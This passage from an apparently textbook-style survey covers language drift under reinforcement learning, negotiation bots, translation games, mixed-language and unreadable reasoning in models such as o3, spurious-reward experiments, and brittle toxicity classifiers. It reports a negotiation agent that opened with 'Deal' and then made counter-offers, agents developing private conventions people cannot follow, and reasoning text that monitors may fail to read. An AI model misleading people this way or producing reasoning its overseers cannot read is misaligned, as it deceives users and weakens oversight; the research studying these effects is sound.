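- Semantic drift affects what words refer to. Another agent used "tree" for the ground.
- Pragmatic drift affects what a listener concludes from a message. The sentence can be grammatical and true, but the agents interpret it in a way that people would not.

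Fluency collapse is an extreme form of structural drift.

Drift happens because a reward for completing a task doesn't penalize unusual language. Suppose a speaker has ten words for telling a listener which of ten objects to pick. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair the words with the objects. Any pairing earns the full reward if both agents use it, but only one is English. Pretraining starts the agents at the English pairing, but the reward does nothing to keep them there. If the speaker happens to use "punk" for a child and the listener guesses correctly, REINFORCE makes "punk" more probable the next time. Similarly, if the listener succeeds without the word "the", dropping it doesn't lower the reward.

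### Agents that learned to negotiate

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain in English. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided five to seven books, hats and balls. Each person had a private value for each kind of item, and the whole set was worth 10 points to both. If they failed to agree, both scored nothing. The researchers first trained a recurrent network to imitate these dialogues. They then had it negotiate with a copy of itself and trained it with REINFORCE, using the points it won as the reward.

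When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept the partner fixed. They also made one ordinary prediction update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. With both measures, the agent's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

The trained agent averaged 7.1 points against its fixed partner, which got 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, slightly below the imitation-only agent's 4.7. It reached a deal with people in 67% of dialogues, compared with 77% for the imitation-only agent. When it failed to reach a deal, it was often because people walked away from its stubborn demands. Holding the partner fixed kept the language close to English, but the agent still learned tactics that worked better on that partner than on people.

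A version that also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end of the conversation, so the simulated partner rarely bargained further. People found this frustrating. This is close to pragmatic drift, since the words were good English but affected the model differently than they affected people.

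In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented their own language. The Register rejected the story that same week in *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), and doubted that the bots' exchanges were a language at all. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) gives an example of the shorthand, in which a bot would write "i i can i i i everything else" to claim three items and leave the rest. According to Kahn, the researchers changed the training settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and then continued the project.

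### A translation game that measures drift

A negotiation has no correct wording, so it is hard to measure how far an agent's language has drifted. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that has one. The first agent translates a French photo caption into English, and the second translates that English into German. Both agents had first learned to translate by training on TED talks. During the game, the second agent trained on the correct German captions by ordinary prediction. The first trained by REINFORCE, and its reward was the log-probability that the second agent gave to the correct German.

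This reward does not score the English. But the dataset includes an English caption for every photo, so the researchers could measure drift by the BLEU score of the English and success by the BLEU score of the German.

They tried adding two terms to the reward. The first was the English message's log-probability under a separate language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The second, called visual grounding, measured how well a network could match the message to the right photo.

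| Training on the game | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with both terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the English caption for an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table", but the second agent still produced an almost perfect German sentence. One first agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 development examples where the English reference had "child", although no training text linked the two words. The agent also had no incentive to end its messages, so the researchers had to cap message length.

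The language model restored much of the grammar but did less to preserve meaning, because it raised the reward for common English whether or not it matched the French. The English no longer described the man's jacket as black, and some captions gained unnecessary quotation marks. Grounding corrected some of these errors because a photo contains information about meaning that a language model lacks, but it only works for things a photo can show. A KL penalty against the original translator might also discourage "punk", because that model's probabilities depend on the French sentence.

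Better translation did not require drift in this game. When only the second agent learned, German improved about three quarters as much as it did in unrestrained training, and the agents trained with both extra terms did better than the unrestrained ones in both languages. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms helped by narrowing the search to sensible messages.

### Seeded iterated learning

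Photos are not available for most tasks. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a method that needs no human data after pretraining:

1. Copy the current speaker, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task together with a listener for a limited number of steps.
3. Let the teacher write messages, and train the student to predict them for a limited number of steps.
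4. Train the student's listener to understand the new student, then return to step 1.

The idea comes from research on how languages evolve as each generation learns from the last. A learner with limited exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than quirks, so many of the teacher's new quirks should disappear when the student imitates it.

Lu and colleagues tested this on the translation game. They replaced REINFORCE with a method that passes an approximate gradient from the listener back to the speaker, but the language still drifted. Ordinary training raised German BLEU from 15.7 to 27.0 but lowered English BLEU from 29.4 to 19.2. Seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU to 28.3 and kept English at its pretrained level.

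They also tried mixing the task reward with prediction training on the original human translations, much as Lewis and colleagues had done. With a small weight on the human text, German improved almost as much but English drifted. Larger weights stopped the drift, but German scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

Seeded iterated learning suppresses drift only while it is running. When Lu and colleagues stopped it early and continued with ordinary training, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. The method also improved the form of the messages more than their meaning. They became more probable under a language model, but a network was no better at matching them to the right photo. Without outside information about what words mean, the student can only imitate its teacher's usage.

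### Fluent, true and misunderstood

Lazaridou and colleagues found a kind of drift that checks on the text cannot detect. In their game, a speaker and a listener both see two cartoon scenes, and the listener has to pick the one the speaker describes. They trained each speaker together with a listener, then gave the speaker's descriptions to people. The table shows how often the listeners and the people picked the right scene from a difficult pair.

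| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward with no English | 98% | 50% |
| Caption model with no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Caption model trained on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Learned choice among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |

The first speaker invented a code that people could not read, so they could only guess. The KL penalty prevented most of the structural drift, but people still understood the penalized speaker less well than the original caption model. People understood the last speaker best because its caption model stayed frozen, so the reward could only affect which of the model's captions the speaker chose.

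To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues then had a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the scene, so every possible message was fluent and true. When training could change only how the speaker chose, the listener agent succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When training could also change how both agents processed images, the listener agent's success rate rose to 96%, while that of human listeners fell to 88%.

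In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess which scene it described, but the listener agent picked correctly. The two agents must have developed a convention that gave the sentence an extra meaning, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. If they always used this sentence for the darker of two scenes, for example, they would succeed every time without saying anything false.

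The problem with this caption appears only when someone outside the pair has to use it. A language model would not detect the problem, and neither would a person checking the caption against the scene. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also trained speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from informative human captions. This raised people's success with the KL-penalized speaker from 69% to 75%, still slightly below their success with the caption model that had no reward training.

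### Mixed languages in reasoning models

Drift returned as a practical problem when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model marked its reasoning with tags. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

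The training used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. The penalty could therefore slow the policy's movement, but it did not keep the policy close to the base model's language.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples and then added a language consistency reward:

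reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The reward is the fraction of words in the target language, so a response with 180 English words out of 200 scores 0.9 when the target is English. DeepSeek-AI tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. The reward doesn't measure whether the words make sense, so a random string of English words would score 1.

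Mixing languages can be useful, which complicates the comparison with drift. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview, which was trained with verifiable rewards, switched languages on 77.4% of them, compared with 8.8% for a related model without that training. In another model, mixing increased during reinforcement learning, and mixed answers earned more reward than single-language answers to the same problems, so the reward encouraged mixing.

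Blocking English words lowered QwQ's accuracy on these problems by 5.6 percentage points. Some of the loss may come from forcing the model to use less probable words. The same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, so switching to English doesn't always help. Li and colleagues also found less language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-R1, contrary to DeepSeek-AI's account. They suspect the cause was their decoding method, which always took the most probable next token.

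Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that mixing increased with problem difficulty, while final answers mostly stayed in the language of the prompt. They attribute this to training that rewards or supervises the answer but leaves the reasoning unconstrained. Mixing can also come from fine-tuning examples, not only from reinforcement learning. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives this explanation for a model called s1, which quotes phrases from a foreign-language question while reasoning in English.

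### Reasoning text that people can't read

Some reasoning text is much stranger than a mixture of languages. In the online discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a commenter quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter compares this to language drift, saying that nothing in training pushed o3 to keep a humanlike style, and argues that an efficient code would not repeat a word. This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture based on samples.

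Reports on later models do not show a steady trend. Some readers found GPT-5.1's reasoning more humanlike than o3's. But Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, reported that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's Codex 5.3 were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Text in those scripts may still be readable to someone who knows the language.

Language drifts in reasoning models for the same basic reason it did in the early agents, because outcome rewards don't constrain the intermediate text. Developers again use human examples and extra rewards to keep that text ordinary. But a reasoning model is the main reader of its own text, and since the same weights write and read it, developers can't hold the listener fixed as Lewis's and Lazaridou's groups did. The effects also differ. Mixed-language reasoning usually keeps the ordinary meanings of words, so a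 bilingual reader can follow it. A repeated "disclaim" may also carry no information for o3, whereas the second translation agent could infer a child from "punk".

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether such text matters by cutting off a model's reasoning at earlier and earlier points and measuring how its answers change. If the answer is the same without the last half, that half had little influence on it. The paper also tests whether an outside reader could reach the same answer from the reasoning. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that the reasoning will pass either test. Fluent reasoning can therefore fail, much as "Mike has a hat" failed with human listeners.

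In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose judging reasoning by whether a weaker model can use it. The weaker model serves as an outside reader, as people did for Lazaridou's group. This suits developers who use cheaper models to monitor stronger ones, but a weaker model may be able to use text that a person can't follow.

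## Loss of variety, and whether the reward does the work

A policy's range of answers can shrink to a few while each answer remains grammatical, sensible and even correct, so reading one output at a time won't reveal the loss of variety. This loss also makes progress harder to interpret, because concentrating on the most probable answers can raise a benchmark score even when the reward carries no information about quality.

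### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p(y) × log p(y)

If four answers are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. Entropy does not depend on whether the answers are right.

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as with best-of-n sampling. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@100 measures how much the policy can solve in 100 attempts.

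The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model picks one of two methods at random, whatever the problem. Algebra solves three quarters of the problems in a benchmark, and drawing a diagram solves the rest. Training on correct answers then favours algebra:

| | Share of attempts using algebra | Entropy of the choice | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
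| After training | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The trained model is better when the user wants a single answer, but worse when they can check a hundred. Learning which method suits each problem would improve the model in both cases, but this is harder than learning a general preference for algebra.

### A constant reward of 1

Researchers in machine translation had already asked how much of an improvement comes from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) took a German–English model that had finished ordinary training and continued training it with REINFORCE on the same dataset. They scored each word as SeqGAN did, by completing the sentence at random, but judged the result with BLEU instead of a discriminator. The model's test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73.

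They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, however bad. The score rose to 30.72.

Choshen and colleagues suspected a "peakiness effect", in which the most probable tokens become more probable whether or not they are the best ones. During training on BLEU, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. A sharper distribution may help by itself, since Caccia's group had already matched the gains of text GANs by lowering the sampling temperature.

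To see what an informative reward could achieve, they simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that started out most probable earned 1, and the rest earned 0. REINFORCE made the best token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started out ranked second. If it started below fourth, its probability barely rose even after a million steps, roughly the length of a real training run. REINFORCE can only reward tokens that the policy samples, and a well-trained translation model rarely samples its fourth choice. When the real model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

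They also examined minimum risk training (MRT), a popular alternative. MRT samples several translations, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and shifts probability toward those with higher rewards. They proved that MRT does not maximize the expected reward, although it often worked well in practice.

### How a reward without information sharpens a policy

With a constant reward, the expected REINFORCE update is zero. The two-token example from the first section shows why the policy changes anyway. Suppose "good" and "bad" each start at a probability of 0.5, both earn a reward of 1, and training uses a step size of 1 with no baseline. Drawing "good" raises its probability to 0.73, and drawing "bad" does the same for "bad". The two updates cancel on average, but each training step applies only one of them, and either one lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.58 nats.

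Suppose the first draw was "good". The next draw is "good" with probability 0.73, and drawing it raises that probability to 0.82. Otherwise the draw is "bad", and the probability of "good" falls to 0.39. The less likely draw causes the larger change, which keeps the average update at zero. But a translation model rarely sees the same context more than a few times during training, so in most contexts the unlikely tokens are never drawn and the likely ones gain probability. When Choshen and colleagues took one constant-reward step from each of 10,000 real distributions, the average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

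The effect depends on the reward being positive on average. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from a constant reward of 1 leaves a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline also stopped learning in their BLEU experiment, where it should have sped learning up, and took this as further evidence that the content of the reward mattered little. However, the constant-reward run still used some information from BLEU, because they used it to decide when to stop training.

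### Translating unfamiliar text

A model that has already trained on a dataset may have little left to learn from it. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) therefore compared two starting models. One had already trained on the TED talks used for reinforcement learning, and the other had trained on a different dataset. The first two columns below show BLEU on held-out talks. The last column shows how much training raised the average probability of the second model's most likely token.

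| Training | Familiar talks | Unfamiliar talks | Rise in top token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| MRT on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

On unfamiliar talks, the constant reward sharpened the model's output distribution more than any other method, but it made translations worse at the usual learning rate and gave an average gain of only 0.09 BLEU at a lower one. Informative rewards gave gains of up to 6.7 BLEU. Contrary to the earlier result, subtracting a baseline helped, because it let the policy move away from translations that scored below average. Sampling at a higher temperature during training also moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks.

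These results are reasonably consistent. On familiar text, every method gained less than 0.6 BLEU, so a gain of 0.4 from a constant reward could look as good as one from using BLEU as the reward. Choshen's group was right that a small improvement after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the reward caused it. But the peakiness effect can't explain the large gains on unfamiliar text.

### Random rewards in mathematics

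The question returned in 2025 with RLVR. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. They tried several rules for which answers earned a reward of 1:

| Rewarded answers | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
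| Answers matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

For Qwen, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. On most other model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, random and incorrect rewards had little effect or lowered accuracy. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

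The peakiness effect of 2019 can't explain why random rewards consistently improved the model in the 2025 experiment. In the 2019 experiment, every sampled token gained probability. GRPO, used in 2025, subtracts the average reward of the answers to each question, so a constant reward gives no update, and Shao and colleagues confirmed that a reward of 0 for everything left the model unchanged. Random rewards do cause updates, but if two of four answers happen to earn 1 and the others 0, the first two become more probable and the others less probable, and correct answers are equally likely to be in either pair.

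The three main candidate explanations are a bias in GRPO, memorized benchmark problems, and useful habits the model already had. The first concerns how noise could amplify anything and the other two concern what it amplifies, so the first could be true alongside either of the others.

### Clipping

GRPO, like PPO, uses clipping to limit how far an update can move a token's probability, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Once the probability passes the upper limit, positive rewards stop having an effect but negative ones still count, so random rewards push it back down on average. Below the lower limit, they push it up. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a token with a probability of 0.5, which can reach both its limits of 0.4 and 0.6, with one at 0.85, which cannot reach its upper limit of 1.02. Only the upward push remains for the second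 token. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. None gave a reliable improvement over 650 steps, although results varied a lot between runs and some runs without clipping did well by chance. Their February 2026 revision still gives clipping as the explanation.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got different results with the same model. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that, with their settings, the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Clipping is therefore unlikely to explain a 21-point gain, though neither group's runs were consistent enough to be sure.

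Clipping clearly affected variety. During training on random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so the gain did not require lower entropy. Lower entropy was not sufficient either, because concentrating on the most likely answers helps only if those answers are mostly right. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME contests, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

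They proposed that strong models benefit more because random rewards harm them less. If a model writes G answers and c of them are correct, random rewards reduce the push towards the correct answers by an average of c × (G − c) / G compared with correct rewards. With 16 answers, the reduction is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This may explain why accurate models train more smoothly. But the average push towards correct answers under random rewards is zero at any level of accuracy, so the calculation does not explain why a model would improve.

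### Memorized benchmarks

Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that benchmark problems were in the training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem from its first 60%. Random rewards could then raise the score by making a model more likely to produce solutions it had memorized.

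For a clean test, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable and mostly negligible gains, and rewarding the opposite of a correct answer quickly ruined the model. The comparison with MATH-500 is not exact, because they replaced the yes-or-no reward with a partial score for being close. Long arithmetic also offers fewer alternative methods than competition problems, so random rewards may have had less to amplify.

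Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the models. Training on incorrect rewards lowered Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers but raised its perplexity on the full text. In Llama and OLMo, it raised both. The researchers then copied activations from a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards into the original one, layer by layer, and found that layers 18 to 20 were especially important for recovering the new correct answers. Scaling certain neurons in those layers could raise or lower performance on contaminated benchmarks.

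This is good evidence that memorized answers contribute to the gain in Qwen. It is weaker evidence that they account for all of it, because Yan and colleagues treated any question that went from wrong to right as leaked. They also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, where performance improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this improvement to better formatting and existing abilities.

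Chen and colleagues argued against contamination by showing a similar gain on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. In one run without clipping, the model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training became unstable. But they also noted that its base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, so this result does not rule out contamination.

### Abilities already present

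Shao and colleagues also identified a habit that random rewards could amplify. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, much more often than those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged across the different rewards, 58.3% of the total gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

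The model could gain much of this without any training. When the researchers made every answer start with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, which fits the idea that amplifying a habit helps only if the habit is already useful. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by the same group, reports that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt improved Qwen's performance by 19.4%. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered Qwen's starting score, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy it had without the format.

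*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best test on uncontaminated problems. It used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training checkpoints. The first version came from the end of pretraining on mostly web text, and the second from shortly afterwards, at the start of mid-training on selected, more task-focused data. Over eight runs, random rewards raised the first version's accuracy by an average of 4.3 points and the second's by 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

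Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, to find out whether the second version simply wrote better answers to learn from. Each row summarizes 16 runs, and the figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
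| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training version gained more in both comparisons, so answer quality can't fully explain the gains. In another experiment, a later version trained on random tokens in place of each question. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem stayed in the prompt, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently elicited useful behaviour that chance updates could strengthen.

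The effect is unreliable. Among twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. The best runs are also selected afterward, using the correct answers. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have become more consistent at producing answers it could already find.

On this evidence, memorization explains part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can also help on problems no model has seen. They seem to help only when the starting model already has useful behaviour, and it is still unclear how chance updates come to favour that behaviour. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random-reward run as a control. Choshen's constant reward served as the same kind of control in 2019.

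### Whether RLVR extends what a model can do

If even random rewards can bring out existing abilities, correct rewards might do little more. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this with pass@k. Models trained with RLVR did better in a few attempts, but their base models overtook them when given many. As in the algebra example, training had made some solutions more reliable and others rarer.

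A correct reward can narrow a policy even among equally good answers. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one has 0.6. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the expected reward is 0.4. The expected REINFORCE update to each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and 0.4. With a step size of 1, the first correct answer's logit rises by 0.18 and the second's by only 0.06, because the policy samples the first more often. The odds between them go from 3 to about 3.4, and later updates widen the gap. In an analysis of small KL penalties, Dymetman gives another reason for narrowing, which is that a concentrated policy is often easier to learn.

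Other results suggest that RLVR can take a model beyond what its base model can do. In the clean arithmetic test, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen trained on correct rewards beat the best of 16 answers from its starting model, but Llama did not. Sixteen attempts are few, however, and Yue's group found that base models often needed many more to catch up with trained ones. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards first increased Qwen's use of code, then reduced it as its reasoning in words became more accurate. Random rewards did not produce this later change, so correct rewards probably taught the model something more.

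A large rise in accuracy doesn't show whether training let the model solve problems that were out of reach or made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. With correct rewards, Mao's version from the end of pretraining improved by an average of 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%. If the starting model had a 2.5% chance on every problem, it would already solve 92% of them within 100 attempts. Training would then have made rare successes reliable, which is very useful. Finding out which happened in a given run requires comparing the model before and after training with many attempts per problem (large k), on problems it can't have memorized.

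### Preserving variety

Adding an entropy bonus to the reward is the simplest way to keep a policy's outputs varied, but Ziegler's group found that it encourages bad alternatives as much as good ones.

The training system DAPO instead raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one update instead of 0.012, so the probability of rare but successful choices can grow faster. Its developers reported that this kept entropy from collapsing and raised the score on AIME 2024 problems from 36% to 38%.

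Chen and colleagues suggest mixing correct and random rewards, because random rewards without clipping raised entropy while accuracy improved. They did not test the mixture, and training without clipping is risky, since the distilled Llama model collapsed around step 150 when trained that way.

Two approaches from 2026 give the policy an explicit target. In Kaddour's Target Policy Optimization, tilting the three answers above with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. The wrong answer becomes less likely, and one correct answer stays three times as likely as the other. The update stops once the policy matches this target, whereas REINFORCE would keep widening the gap between the two correct answers. The method had low error rates on reversed sequences, but Kaddour did not measure variety there. Dymetman's version, which puts the target first in the KL divergence, kept variety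 in its toy test but reduced correctness.

Developers can also make pass@k the training objective. An improvement in a problem's success rate p then counts k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much as it does under pass@1. For k = 8, this factor is 5.6 for a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems the policy rarely solves and does little to make it reliable on the rest. This suits uses where someone can check several answers and keep one that works.

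## Brittleness

A reward or steering method is brittle if it fails outside the conditions in which developers fitted it. Unlike reward hacking, this can happen when nothing is being optimized to raise the score. In *reWordBench*, for example, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed only the layout of the final answers in mathematics solutions. The share of pairs in which one reward model scored the correct solution higher fell from over 95% to 73%. Brittle rewards are also easier to hack, because a policy trained for high scores tends to find texts that the reward scores wrongly.

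Brittleness has three main sources:

- The text changes. A classifier trained on online comments may misjudge text from a language model.
- The training data contain spurious cues, which are features that accompany a label without justifying it. If many insults mention a minority, a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as an insult.
- The result depends on settings or random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

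All three caused trouble around 2020, when researchers tried to detoxify language models, that is, to stop them from writing insults, slurs and threats.

### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, compared five steering methods on the smallest GPT-2. They used the first halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages as prompts, and the model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

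| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 48% | 88% |
| Control code for non-toxic text | 44% | 84% |
| Ban on a list of offensive words | 43% | 81% |
| Bonus for tokens typical of non-toxic text | 39% | 80% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 17% | 49% |

The word ban achieved little, since a sentence can be insulting without any listed word. PPLM did best, but it had fewer chances to fail. It was so slow that Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with it, compared with 25 for the other methods. If all prompts were equally risky, a 17% chance of at least one failure in 10 attempts would become 37% in 25. Prompts differ in risk, so the actual increase is probably smaller, but further training may have worked about as well as PPLM.

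All these numbers depend on the Perspective classifier, which was less accurate on machine-written text even before the model was steered. In a small check, the researchers' own judgments agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

### Comparing the scores with human ratings

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, checked the scores more thoroughly. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and detoxified it in three ways:

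- They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data and trained the model again. The strictest filter left only 22% of the documents.
- They filtered the output with a separate classifier based on BERT. The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping as soon as one scored below 0.01, and otherwise returned the one with the lowest score.
- They applied PPLM.

In automatic evaluation, the strictest training filter and the output filter together cut the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 44% to 1%. For toxic prompts, the share fell from 87% to 8%.

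The researchers then selected 300 continuations for each setting, deliberately including many with high scores, and at least three people rated each one. The ratings confirmed that detoxification reduced average toxicity. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

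With any imperfect classifier, detoxification would somewhat increase the share of flagged texts that are false alarms, because it leaves much less toxic text to find. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's output is toxic, 82% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces toxic output to 0.5%, only 17% of the texts flagged by the same classifier are toxic.

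### One classifier for steering and evaluation

The same invented classifier shows why developers shouldn't use one classifier both to filter texts and to measure toxicity. Of 1,000 texts, 100 of them toxic, it flags 80 toxic and 18 harmless ones. If developers remove the flagged texts and test the rest with the same classifier, measured toxicity is zero, but 20 of the remaining 902 texts are toxic. If the 18 harmless texts they removed were about gay people, the model can no longer write about gay people, and the toxicity score doesn't reflect that loss.

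Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to compute the automatic scores. They avoided this overlap for the output filter by using a separate classifier, but they had trained it on online comments, as Perspective's developers had, so the two probably share some mistakes. Only the human ratings were independent of both classifiers.

### Harm to minority dialects and topics

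In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) traced such mistakes to two biases in the training labels. Many toxic comments target minorities, so words for these groups occur unusually often in toxic text. Annotators who don't know African-American English also tend to mistake it for offensive language.

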